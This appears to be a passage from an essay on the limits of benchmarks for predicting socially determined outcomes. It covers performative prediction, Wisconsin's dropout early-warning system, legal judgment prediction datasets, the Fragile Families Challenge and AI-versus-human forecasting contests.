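A benchmark builder can avoid outdated labels by keeping only cases decided after the last rule change. For tax, the earlier Thai benchmark used only rulings issued after 2021 that matched the latest revenue code, and none of its citations was out of date two years later. But this left only 50 questions, so the standard error for a system that is right 80 per cent of the time is almost 6 percentage points.

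Large benchmarks are easier to build when questions can be generated automatically. *OKBench* (2025) provides software that generates new factual questions on demand, which also makes it unlikely that a model has seen the answers in training. But a model tested in March and a model tested in June answer different questions, so a fair comparison requires running both on the same set. Builders who need new court rulings also can't use this method, because they have to wait for courts to issue them.

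A split by date can also show whether a system trained on old cases still works on new ones. A drop in accuracy could come from a new rule or a new caseload. If accuracy falls on cases the reform affected but holds steady on the others, the new rule is the likely cause. In the Thai experiment, questions whose statutes had not changed served as a control, and switching between the two sets of texts moved scores on them by only 0.01 points.

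The most useful test for an agency choosing a system to decide next year's claims would include next year's rules and update the correct answers for the claims they affect. Questions that specify a date would be better for an appeal tribunal, because it has to judge old decisions by the rules in force at the time.

### Predictions that change the outcome

All of these repairs assume that the right answer does not depend on the system under test. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study cases where it does. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts that a customer may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

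The usual theory of machine learning measures a model's average loss over a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace this population with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when an institution uses a model with parameters $\theta$. The average loss under those conditions is the performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z; \theta)$$

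Here $Z$ is a case with its outcome and $\ell$ is the loss. The parameters appear twice because the model makes the predictions and its use also affects the outcomes used to score them.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on those data would return the same model:

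$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(Z; \theta)$$

These can be different models, as a version of their coin-flip example shows. Suppose a bank lends to a risky group, of whom 70 per cent would default if predictions had no influence, and a safe group, of whom 30 per cent would. The bank predicts a default rate of $0.5 + \theta$ for the risky group and $0.5 - \theta$ for the safe one. Its predictions move the actual rates to $0.7 + 0.2\theta$ and $0.3 - 0.2\theta$.

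A model trained on the old data predicts a 70 per cent default rate for the risky group, and its use raises the actual rate to 74 per cent. After retraining, it predicts 74 per cent and the actual rate rises to 74.8. Repeated retraining converges on a stable model, which correctly predicts a rate of 75 per cent and has an average squared error of 0.1875. But a bank that predicted 83.3 per cent would have a slightly lower error, 0.1833, even though only 76.7 per cent of the risky group would then default. Exaggerated predictions push the actual rates further from 50 per cent, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. The model with the best possible score therefore overstates the risk and causes extra defaults in the risky group.

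### When retraining settles down

Institutions often respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The constant $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The stronger the curve, the less the best model moves when the data change. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. In the loan example, each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance.

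If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a pupil will drop out unless a model puts her risk of dropping out at 50 per cent or more, in which case her school helps her and she graduates. A model that predicts no risk is wrong, because she drops out. Retrained on that outcome, it predicts that she is certain to drop out, and is wrong again because she gets help. With further retraining, it alternates between these two predictions forever. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 50 per cent, the lowest risk that still gets her help.

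Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that, in general, a stable model can be far from optimal. An institution also seldom knows $\varepsilon$, because it would have to know how people would respond to models it has not used.

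### A useful warning that counts as an error

Suppose a model flags 20 of 100 pupils as likely to drop out. Without help, 12 of those 20 would drop out, as would 4 of the other 80. The school gives tutors to the flagged pupils, and 9 of the 12 who would have dropped out graduate.

| | Nobody gets help | Flagged pupils get help |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pupils who drop out | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Other pupils who drop out | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
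| Accuracy of the model | 88% | 79% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "graduates" | 84% | 93% |

The model loses 9 points of accuracy because its warnings worked. A program that predicts graduation for everyone now scores 14 points higher, though it would have helped nobody. The label "graduated" is accurate for each of the nine pupils, but the warning was about what would happen if the school did nothing.

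Self-fulfilling predictions have the opposite effect. If teachers gave up on flagged pupils and more of them dropped out, the model's accuracy would rise.

### The Wisconsin early-warning system

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System for its public schools. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, such as test scores and family income, to predict whether they would finish high school on time. Each pupil got a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders whose outcomes were known in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

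The system ranked pupils fairly well. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent at moderate risk and under 70 per cent at high risk. But its scores understated pupils' chances of graduating. Either successful help or a badly calibrated model could produce this pattern, though poor calibration is probably the main cause here. White pupils with a score of around 0.35 graduated about 80 per cent of the time, and the gap between score and graduation rate is far larger than any effect of the labels that the researchers detected.

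To estimate that effect, they used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. The system added a margin of error, usually about 0.03, to each pupil's score and assigned the high-risk label if the result was below 0.785. Pupils just on either side of this cutoff were nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates there would be due to the label. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

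These results are compatible with no effect and also with a large one. An increase of 5 points is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile in Wisconsin and one at the 85th. The study began with 215,000 pupils, but only 1,888 were close enough to the high-risk line to be included in the main comparison. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the line, and is weak evidence about the effect on those with the very lowest scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what help schools gave in response to the scores. If the true effect is zero, we can't tell from the records whether the help didn't work or schools never gave it.

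The Wisconsin researchers also argue that schools may not have needed individual predictions. If help works equally well for every pupil who is not already very likely to graduate, predictions based only on facts about schools and districts could identify a group at least as suitable for help. Adding facts about individuals made the predictions slightly more accurate, so a benchmark would rank the model that includes them first, even if using it led to no more graduations.

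### Looping effects

The idea that classifying people changes them is older than Perdomo and colleagues' mathematics. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect, notably in *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995). People, unlike quarks, can react to how they are classified. When they learn that experts have put them in a category, they may see themselves and act differently. The experts' description then no longer fits, so they revise it, which can start the process again. One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality disorder, whose typical symptoms changed as patients and therapists learned what to expect.

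The tutoring example does not require such awareness, since a tutor can help a pupil who has never heard of her score. A looping effect would occur if she learned that she was "high risk" and lost heart, or worked harder to prove the school wrong. Some former Wisconsin pupils worried that the label would be discouraging. "You're already labeling them," one told reporters for The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Her remark does not show that labels discouraged anyone. The estimate of 4.8 points would include any discouragement along with the benefits of extra help, so a small total could combine two larger effects that partly cancel out.

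Looping effects are also hard to fit into the theory of performative prediction. The theory assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. But if a category gradually changes what people in it are like, a model's effect also depends on what came before it.

### What a fixed test set cannot estimate

A fixed test set records one outcome for each pupil, under whatever predictions and help the school used at the time. It can show how well a new model would have predicted those outcomes, but not what would have happened to a flagged pupil without the flag, how much the flag helped, or how pupils would fare under a model that no school has used. For the same reason, it can't be used to determine the performative risk of a new model or the constant $\varepsilon$.

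Later data alone do not show why a model's accuracy changed. If accuracy falls after a school starts using a model, the predictions may have led to help that worked, the graduation rules may have changed, or the school may have taken in different pupils. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) tries to separate changes that predictions cause from other changes in a stream of data. Randomly choosing which predictions people see is a more direct way to measure the predictions' effect.

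Suppose a model flags 200 pupils, and a lottery decides which 100 of the flags reach the schools. Of the 100 pupils whose flags stay hidden, 60 drop out, compared with 15 of the 100 whose flags are delivered. The hidden group shows that the model was right about the pupils' risk, which was 60 per cent without a warning. Delivering a flag therefore prevented dropout for about 45 in every 100 pupils, give or take 12. Detecting an effect as small as the one estimated in Wisconsin would require a much larger lottery, with about 1,000 pupils in each group for a good chance of detecting a rise of 5 points.

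A lottery among all pupils, including those whom the model considers safe, can even evaluate models that nobody has used. Let $A_i$ record whether the school received a flag for pupil $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the lottery would produce that result. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the pupil graduated and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(x_i)$ the decision that a new model would make. The graduation rate under the new model is then approximately

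$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbb{1}[A_i = \pi(x_i)]}{p_i}\, Y_i$$

The formula keeps only the pupils whose lottery result matched the new model's decision. If a fair coin decided each flag, each of these pupils counts twice, to make up for those left out. The result estimates how many pupils would graduate under the new model, which is closer to what a school wants to know than how many predictions would match the record.

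The calculation assumes that each pupil's outcome depends only on that pupil's own flag. This assumption fails if a school has 20 tutors and the new model would flag 50 pupils, or if helping one pupil also keeps a friend in school. Assigning whole schools at random accounts for effects among classmates, but it requires many schools. Hiding a warning is also hard to justify when schools have help to spare and good reason to think it works. If there are fewer tutors than flagged pupils, some pupils will go without help anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose among those with similar needs.

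## Predicting court rulings, life outcomes and world events

Assigning warnings by lottery can show how much they help pupils. Many benchmarks test something easier, which is whether a system can predict how a court will rule, how a child will do at school, or what a company or government will do next. In all three cases people produce the outcome, and no set of rules fully determines it. The benchmarks differ in what information the system gets beforehand, who decides the correct answer, and what conclusions a good score supports.

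| | Court rulings | Life outcomes | World events |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system usually sees | The judge's account of the facts, written with the ruling | Survey answers from years earlier | News up to the day of the forecast |
| Who settles the answer | The judge, subject to appeal | The family, in a later survey | The organiser, under a rule published beforehand |
| What a good score supports | The system can tell from the judge's account how the judge ruled | The system can predict this outcome from these answers | The system forecasts questions of this kind better than its rivals |

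### Facts that only the judge could write

Some systems for "legal judgment prediction" have achieved very high accuracy. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, mention one with 99 per cent accuracy on French courts and another with 98 per cent on the European Court of Human Rights. To build a benchmark for this task, researchers usually download published judgments, remove the decision, and give the system the section in which the judge sets out the facts. The label is the decision from the same document.

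The facts section of a judgment is not available before the ruling. During a case, each side gives its own account and revises it in reply to the other, and witnesses may say something new at the hearing. The judge decides which conflicting accounts to believe, then writes down the facts that matter under the legal rules the judge considers relevant. For example, a shopper who sues over a fall might say the floor was wet, while the cleaner says it was dry. If the judgment states that the floor was dry, a system can guess that the shopper lost with almost no knowledge of the law.

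Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers in English, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them, about 7 per cent, used data suitable for prediction. The reviewers could not tell whether three others did, because their data were private. The 12 suitable papers reported scores between 56 and 79 per cent.

An earlier study by Medvedeva and others compared predictions of the human rights court's rulings based on facts from the final judgments with predictions based on the summaries that the court publishes soon after it receives a complaint. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the violations a model finds with how often its findings are right. The best model scored 0.92 with the facts from the judgments but only 0.64 with the summaries. Some of this gap may come from facts that emerged during the case, and some from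 the way judges write. The lower score is the relevant one for a lawyer advising a client at the start of a case, who has neither the later facts nor the judges' wording.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "prediction", which in machine learning can mean any answer about a case the system has not seen, even one a court decided ten years ago. Medvedeva and McBride think the problem is not only terminology, because the usual benchmarks do not measure how well a system would forecast a ruling. They seem to be right. The benchmarks might still support a narrower conclusion about how well a system applies the law to settled facts, but that test is also too easy when the judge has selected the facts to explain the decision. Medvedeva and McBride do not object to training a system on old judgments, as long as the test uses only material from before the ruling.

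Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* that researchers still measure legal accuracy mainly with exam questions and judgment prediction.

### Starting from the evidence

A more realistic test starts from what the two sides bring to court. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) divides a judge's work into finding the facts and applying the law to them. A "legal fact" is one that the judge accepts as proved. The judge bases the ruling on it even if it is false, just as the score in Hart's game depends on what the scorer announced.

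In one of their cases, a landlord demanded 142,082 yuan from a restaurant tenant, claiming that the tenant had still not moved out on 7 July 2023. The tenant produced a closure application and a chat record to show that the restaurant had closed on 31 May. The judge found that the tenant had not left before 7 July and owed rent for June, and awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan. A system that predicts the ruling from the evidence has to choose between the two dates, whereas a system that uses the judge's findings of fact is given the date the judge already chose.

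The dataset contains 657 Chinese civil cases with 1,630 claims, each of which the court supported fully, supported partly or rejected. Always answering "fully supported" would be right 38.7 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of six models, was right on 50.8 per cent of claims when it read the evidence and on 56.4 per cent when it read the judge's findings of fact. When it first predicted those findings and then used its prediction, it was right on 52.6 per cent.

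That gap of 5.6 points is much smaller than the one at the human rights court, possibly because the evidence lists also come from judgments. Legal experts discarded judgments that described the evidence too vaguely, and Liu and colleagues then had a language model extract the lists from the rest. The lists therefore contain what the judge thought worth recording, with a note of what each item was meant to prove. A litigant's own files would be messier, so the true gap could well be larger.

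The models' predictions also tended to favour the plaintiff. When Claude worked from facts it had predicted, it was right on 85 per cent of claims in cases that the plaintiff won outright, but on only 43 per cent in cases that the plaintiff lost. Its overall accuracy would therefore change with the share of cases in the dataset that plaintiffs lost, even if its skill stayed the same.

### Appeals and reversals

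Predicting appeals seems like a fairer test, because the first court's judgment exists before the appeal court rules. *AppealCase* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,000 matched pairs of first and appeal judgments from Chinese civil cases. The appeal court changed the original ruling in half of the pairs. The researchers seem to have chosen this even split, so it doesn't show how often appeals succeed.

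In the main task, a model is given the first judgment and the grounds of appeal, and predicts the reasons, if any, for which the appeal court will reverse. On the 5,481 cases in which neither side submitted anything new, the best of 20 models had an F1 score of 44.6 per cent. Further training on such cases raised one model's score to 56.1 per cent. The other 4,519 cases involved new information, usually new evidence. For these, the models were also given the appeal court's description of the facts, and the best score without further training was 57.4 per cent.

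The higher score may come from the new evidence, but it may also come from hints about the result, because the added text is taken from the finished appeal judgment. Even the grounds of appeal are given in the appeal court's words. AppealCase is closer to a real forecast than most legal benchmarks, but it isn't quite one because the first judgment is the only input that certainly predates the appeal ruling.

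Reversals also affect benchmarks that contain no appeals. If a higher court had overturned the ruling against the restaurant, the label "partly supported" would still match the first court's decision, but it would no longer reflect what the restaurant owed.

Using American appeals is another way to avoid the problem of facts, because appeal courts do not hear new evidence or reconsider who was telling the truth. They only decide whether a legal error affected the trial. *AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 471 appeals in negligence cases, in which someone seeks money for harm caused by another person's carelessness. Law students marked the passages of each judgment that give the facts, the history of the case, the relevant precedents, the court's reasoning and the outcome. The researchers could then hide the passages that reveal the result.

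Predicting the outcome from the facts and the history alone was hard for models, and adding the precedents barely helped. The researchers acknowledge that adding the court's reasoning made the task more like extracting the outcome than predicting it. The facts still come from the appeal judgment, so a judge's choice of what to mention could influence even the hardest version.

Sesodia and colleagues also say that human experts should score close to 100 per cent on a good dataset of this kind. That standard is doubtful because appeal judges sometimes disagree about the same case, so the highest achievable accuracy could be well below 100 per cent. A dataset that experts found easy would probably also leave out the appeals that most need a court to decide them.

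### Disputes that never reach a judge

Sesodia and colleagues note that most American negligence cases settle before trial. Rulings are therefore selective labels, and the parties do much of the selecting. They have good reason to settle when both can see who would win, since a trial would only add costs.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 disputes are clear and 200 are uncertain. Of these, 140 go to trial, 40 clear and 100 uncertain, and the parties settle the rest. A system can correctly predict which side a judge would favour in 95 per cent of clear disputes and 60 per cent of uncertain ones.

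| | Clear | Uncertain | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes | 800 | 200 | 88% |
| Disputes that reach a ruling | 40 | 100 | 70% |

The figure from a benchmark of court rulings would be 70 per cent, which is the right one for someone forecasting trials. A lawyer with a new client would prefer the figure for all disputes, but nobody can check it because no judge ruled on the 860 that settled. A party could also settle because of the forecast, which would move the case from one row to the other.

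Appeals add further selection because many losing parties never appeal. The human rights court publishes early summaries for only some of the applications it has accepted. Doing well on these summaries is therefore little evidence that a system can predict the outcome for someone still deciding whether to apply.

Medvedeva and McBride recommend a simple but slow test in which researchers collect documents from pending cases, record the systems' predictions, and wait for the rulings. This would guarantee that no input contains traces of the decision, but the test would still cover only disputes that reach a decision.

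### The Fragile Families Challenge

Studies that follow people over many years have the right order by design, because researchers record the inputs long before the outcome. The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study followed 4,242 families who had a child around 2000 in large American cities. Many of the parents were unmarried, and the families were poorer on average than the general population. Researchers surveyed them six times between the child's birth and age 15.

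In 2017, before the age-15 results were public, a group of sociologists turned the study into a contest. Competitors received 12,942 features of each family from the surveys up to age 9 and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), material hardship, eviction, layoff and job training. They could see the outcomes for about half the families, while the organisers withheld others for the final scoring. In total, 160 teams submitted models.

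The score compares a model with someone who ignores the features and predicts the training average for every family. With $y_i$ for the outcome of family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the prediction and $\bar{y}$ for the average outcome in the training data, it is

$$R^2_{\text{holdout}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the training average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoff. A score of 0.19 means that the average squared error was 19 per cent lower than when predicting the training average. The typical error, its square root, was only 10 per cent lower.

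*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because some outcomes are much rarer than others. Layoff affected 21 per cent of the training families and eviction 6 per cent. For yes-or-no outcomes, the squared error is the Brier score. Predicting a 21 per cent chance of layoff for every family would give an expected Brier score of about 0.166, and the best model would have reduced that to about 0.161.

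*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best models were only slightly better than a simple one. Prediction error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the team's technique. This is good evidence that a better choice among the techniques available in 2017 would not have helped much. It is weaker evidence that the families themselves were hard to predict, because all the teams had the same survey answers and would have missed whatever the surveys left out.

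### Two sources of error

Concluding that lives are unpredictable requires assuming that the best score anyone achieved is close to the best score anyone could achieve. Freiesleben and Zezulka's concept of auxiliary validity concerns this assumption.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, show why the step is hard. Write $X$ for a child's recorded features, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat{f}(X)$ for the prediction. The expected squared error has two parts:

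$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat{f}(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Suppose many children have identical survey answers, but half have a grade average of 2.0 and half have 3.0. The best prediction for all of them is 2.5, and its average squared error of 0.25 is the irreducible error. A model that predicts 2.7 adds a learning error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total of 0.29.

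In the Challenge, researchers could observe only the total error, not how much of it was irreducible. The best model for grades had an error of 0.81, on a scale where predicting the average has an error of 1. If all of that error was irreducible, no method could have explained more than 0.19 of the variation with those features. But if 0.31 was irreducible and 0.50 was learning error, a perfect method would have explained 0.69. The contest therefore shows that at least about a fifth of the variation in grades was predictable, but not how much more might have been.

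The learning error is likely to be large, because the teams had only 2,121 families with known grades to learn from and the data had 12,942 features. Even if each feature had only two possible values, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

Error is "irreducible" if no method can remove it while the features and the outcome stay the same. Asking one more useful question in the survey could still reduce it.

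### What forty families said

To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg and colleagues conducted 114 interviews with 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted, and some whose grades were close to the prediction. Each family's main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

Some of the causes arose after the last survey used for prediction. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood and two working parents. Then her father died and her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually left high school. A boy called Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term that counted for the study, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15. His mother ended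 the arrangement, and his grades recovered.

In other cases, the surveys had missed something that already existed. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, and the model had predicted 3.04. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights with her mother and said her mother sometimes called the police. Her grade average was 1.25, and the model had predicted 2.71.

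These accounts show convincingly that the surveys left out important events, but they are less convincing as explanations of the prediction errors. Families know how things turned out, and it is easy to find a cause for a bad year afterwards. To show that a death in the family explains low grades, one would also need to know the grades of other bereaved children with the same survey answers. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

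The interviews also give reason to doubt the label. Charles's low average was accurate for one term but was a poor description of his school career. If half of the variation in a single term's grades comes from such passing circumstances, no prediction made at age 9 could score above 0.5, however well it captured the child's lasting abilities.

### Evidence for a real limit

To show that an outcome is unpredictable, researchers would have to rule out other explanations for a low score. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for varied models, enough data for the best of them to approach the best possible model, and evidence that missing features or a badly chosen outcome did not cause the low score. The Challenge had a good variety of models but met the other requirements poorly.

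Researchers could test whether the amount of data limits the score by training the same methods on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 families. If the score kept rising, learning error would still be part of the problem. If it levelled off for several very different methods, a limit on predictability would become more plausible. Researchers could also average grades over several terms and add features suggested by interviews, such as help from relatives and neighbours.

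Even then, the limit would hold only for a particular set of features and a particular gap in time. A survey at age 9 could not record that Bella's father would later die, but one at age 14 might have recorded his death. Adding features could also make predictions worse, because it lowers the irreducible error but makes the patterns harder to learn from the same number of families.

Other results suggest that "life outcomes" is too broad a category for a single conclusion about predictability. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their forties in which predictions of hourly wages scored 0.53 on the scale used in the Challenge. They conclude, more modestly, that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, especially for young and disadvantaged people. The evidence supports this conclusion well, and it matters to any agency that plans to make such predictions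 from ordinary records.

### How a forecasting question gets its answer

Contests about world events also collect forecasts before the outcome, and they specify in advance how to determine the answer. According to *FutureEval*, the forecasting website Metaculus runs its main contest for AI systems every four months. One question in the spring 2026 round was whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026.

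The published question on whether OpenAI will go public specifies a document, the authority that receives it and a deadline. This is clearer than "Is OpenAI about to go public?", because people could disagree about what "about to" means. OpenAI decides whether to file the document but has no say in what counts as filing. Each system receives the question with background, resolution criteria and fine print, and gives a probability. After the event or the deadline, the organisers apply the criteria and record the answer.

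Publishing a rule in advance does not prevent every dispute. In 2025, users of the betting site Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. The rule relied on a consensus of credible reporting but left the meaning of "suit" open, and the dispute was about that meaning rather than what he had worn. Holders of a cryptocurrency token, who vote on disputed questions for the site, settled on "no".

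The people who vote on such disputes may also have bet on them. Della Penna (2026) states in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that paid advisers should not write the answer key that determines their own reward. This principle also applies to courts, in a way, since a judge's statement of the facts is both part of the answer and the usual input for predicting it.

Organisers can also annul a question that turns out to be faulty. Metaculus excluded annulled questions and others with resolution problems from its comparison between people and AI systems. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) records the date on which Metaculus resolved or annulled each question, which can be later than the event. A forecast made between the two dates might look accurate only because the forecaster had read the news.

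Leaving out faulty questions is reasonable, but the score then covers only events that fit a clear rule. A question writer can easily settle whether a welfare reform passes by June, but would have more trouble settling whether it makes claimants better off. That question would need a proxy, such as the poverty rate two years later. Publishing the proxy in advance stops anyone from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but doesn't make it a better measure of whether claimants benefited.

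### Professional forecasters and bots

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Its head-to-head score uses logarithms. If the bots gave probability $p$ to the answer that turned out to be right on a yes-or-no question, and the professionals gave it $q$, the bots' score is

$$100 \ln \frac{p}{q}$$

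It is zero when the teams do equally well and negative when the professionals do better.

| Round | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

At a gap of −20, the bots would typically give the right answer a probability of 57 per cent when the professionals gave it 70. At −0.26, the two probabilities would be almost the same. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest gap could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.935$). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true gap could still noticeably favour either team. The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

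The professionals still did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer round, compared with nine in the spring. Averaging helped the bots only when the organisers chose good ones, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Other contests show that results depend heavily on which human forecasts the AI is compared with. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in such contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their views. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, but the objection is sound. Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters answer new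 questions in every round.

For some questions, ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price, which is itself a forecast by many traders. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could get a respectable score on those questions by copying the price. The paper also finds that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale's reference point had moved, while their adjusted score stayed the same.

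All these scores are relative. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that even a perfect record means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. A near tie between people and bots could mean that both are close to the best possible forecast, or that both miss the same things. As in the Fragile Families Challenge, the best score so far is not an upper limit on how accurate predictions can be.

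There is some evidence about the absolute quality of forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts on some important subjects were systematically biased. Groups made these forecasts, so the study is weak evidence about any one system, but it shows that forecasters can assign useful probabilities to events that depend on human decisions.

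### Writing the answer key afterwards

Waiting for events takes months, so some researchers use past events instead. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, built 25,364 yes-or-no questions from five episodes, including a dispute over American tariffs. They replaced the names and shifted the dates so that models could not answer from memory. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 75.0 out of 100. Always answering "50 per cent" on such questions would score 50.

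Disguising the names and dates seems to have mattered little for these questions, since restoring the real ones raised scores by only one point on average. The answer key is a bigger worry. An automated process collected news and social media posts, arranged them in a timeline, and derived the questions and answers from it. If the timeline lacks an event that happened, a model that predicted it may lose credit, and nobody had set a definition of the event before it took place.

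The number of questions is also misleading because thousands of them concern the same five episodes, so one surprise can affect a large share of the answers. Wang and colleagues found that the gaps between models varied widely from one episode to the next. The penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. This is not a proper scoring rule, but the researchers found that proper rules ranked the models in the same order.

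### Applying the method to courts

The Metaculus results are the strongest evidence that a benchmark can measure how well systems forecast socially determined outcomes. Forecasters submit their predictions before the outcome is known, the rule for settling each question is public, and someone else applies it. The outcome doesn't have to be fair, rational or repeatable. For example, whether a committee will approve a plan has a definite answer even if another committee would have decided differently.

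Courts could supply questions of the same kind. Organisers could ask whether the published judgment in a pending lawsuit will award the claimant any money by 30 June. Systems would see only the documents that the two sides had filed by the forecast date, as Medvedeva and McBride recommend. Organisers could also include settlement as a possible answer, so that disputes would stay in the benchmark even if no judge ruled on them. The parties often keep the terms of a settlement secret, but court records usually show that the case has ended.

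A system that scores well on such questions would be useful to a lawyer advising a client about the likely result. Its score would not show that it can determine what the law requires, because a forecaster can earn full credit for predicting a judge's mistaken ruling.

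## From a benchmark score to a decision to use a system

Suppose every label in the benefit benchmark is right, and a system matches 95 per cent of them. The agency still has to decide whether its officials should use the system. To get from the score to a decision, it would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. The model answers 95 per cent of the test claims correctly.
2. So it is good at applying the benefit rules.
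3. So a product that uses the model to search the agency's files and draft decisions will draft good ones.
4. So the decisions will be good after officials have checked the drafts.
5. So claimants will be better off, at an acceptable cost, if the agency buys the product.

The benchmark recorded only the first of these. The others are about a general ability, a product with a search tool, officials at work and the lives of claimants, and the test did not cover any of them.

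### Sound studies that do not combine

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that such a chain can fail even if good evidence supports each link. Write $C_1$ and $C_2$ for two inferences, and $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ for the claim that the evidence for $C$ is strong enough for the intended use. Then

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

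where $C_2 \circ C_1$ means drawing the first inference and then applying the second to its conclusion.

Sometimes the two studies test different things. In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in drafts from a product that finds its own texts. These results do not show that the lawyers' final memos are nearly all sound. If the product's search misses a case that controls the answer on a fifth of requests, a fifth of the memos are defective, even though both percentages are accurate. Neither study would detect the problem, because the benchmark supplied the texts and the lawyers were looking for invented citations, not missing ones.

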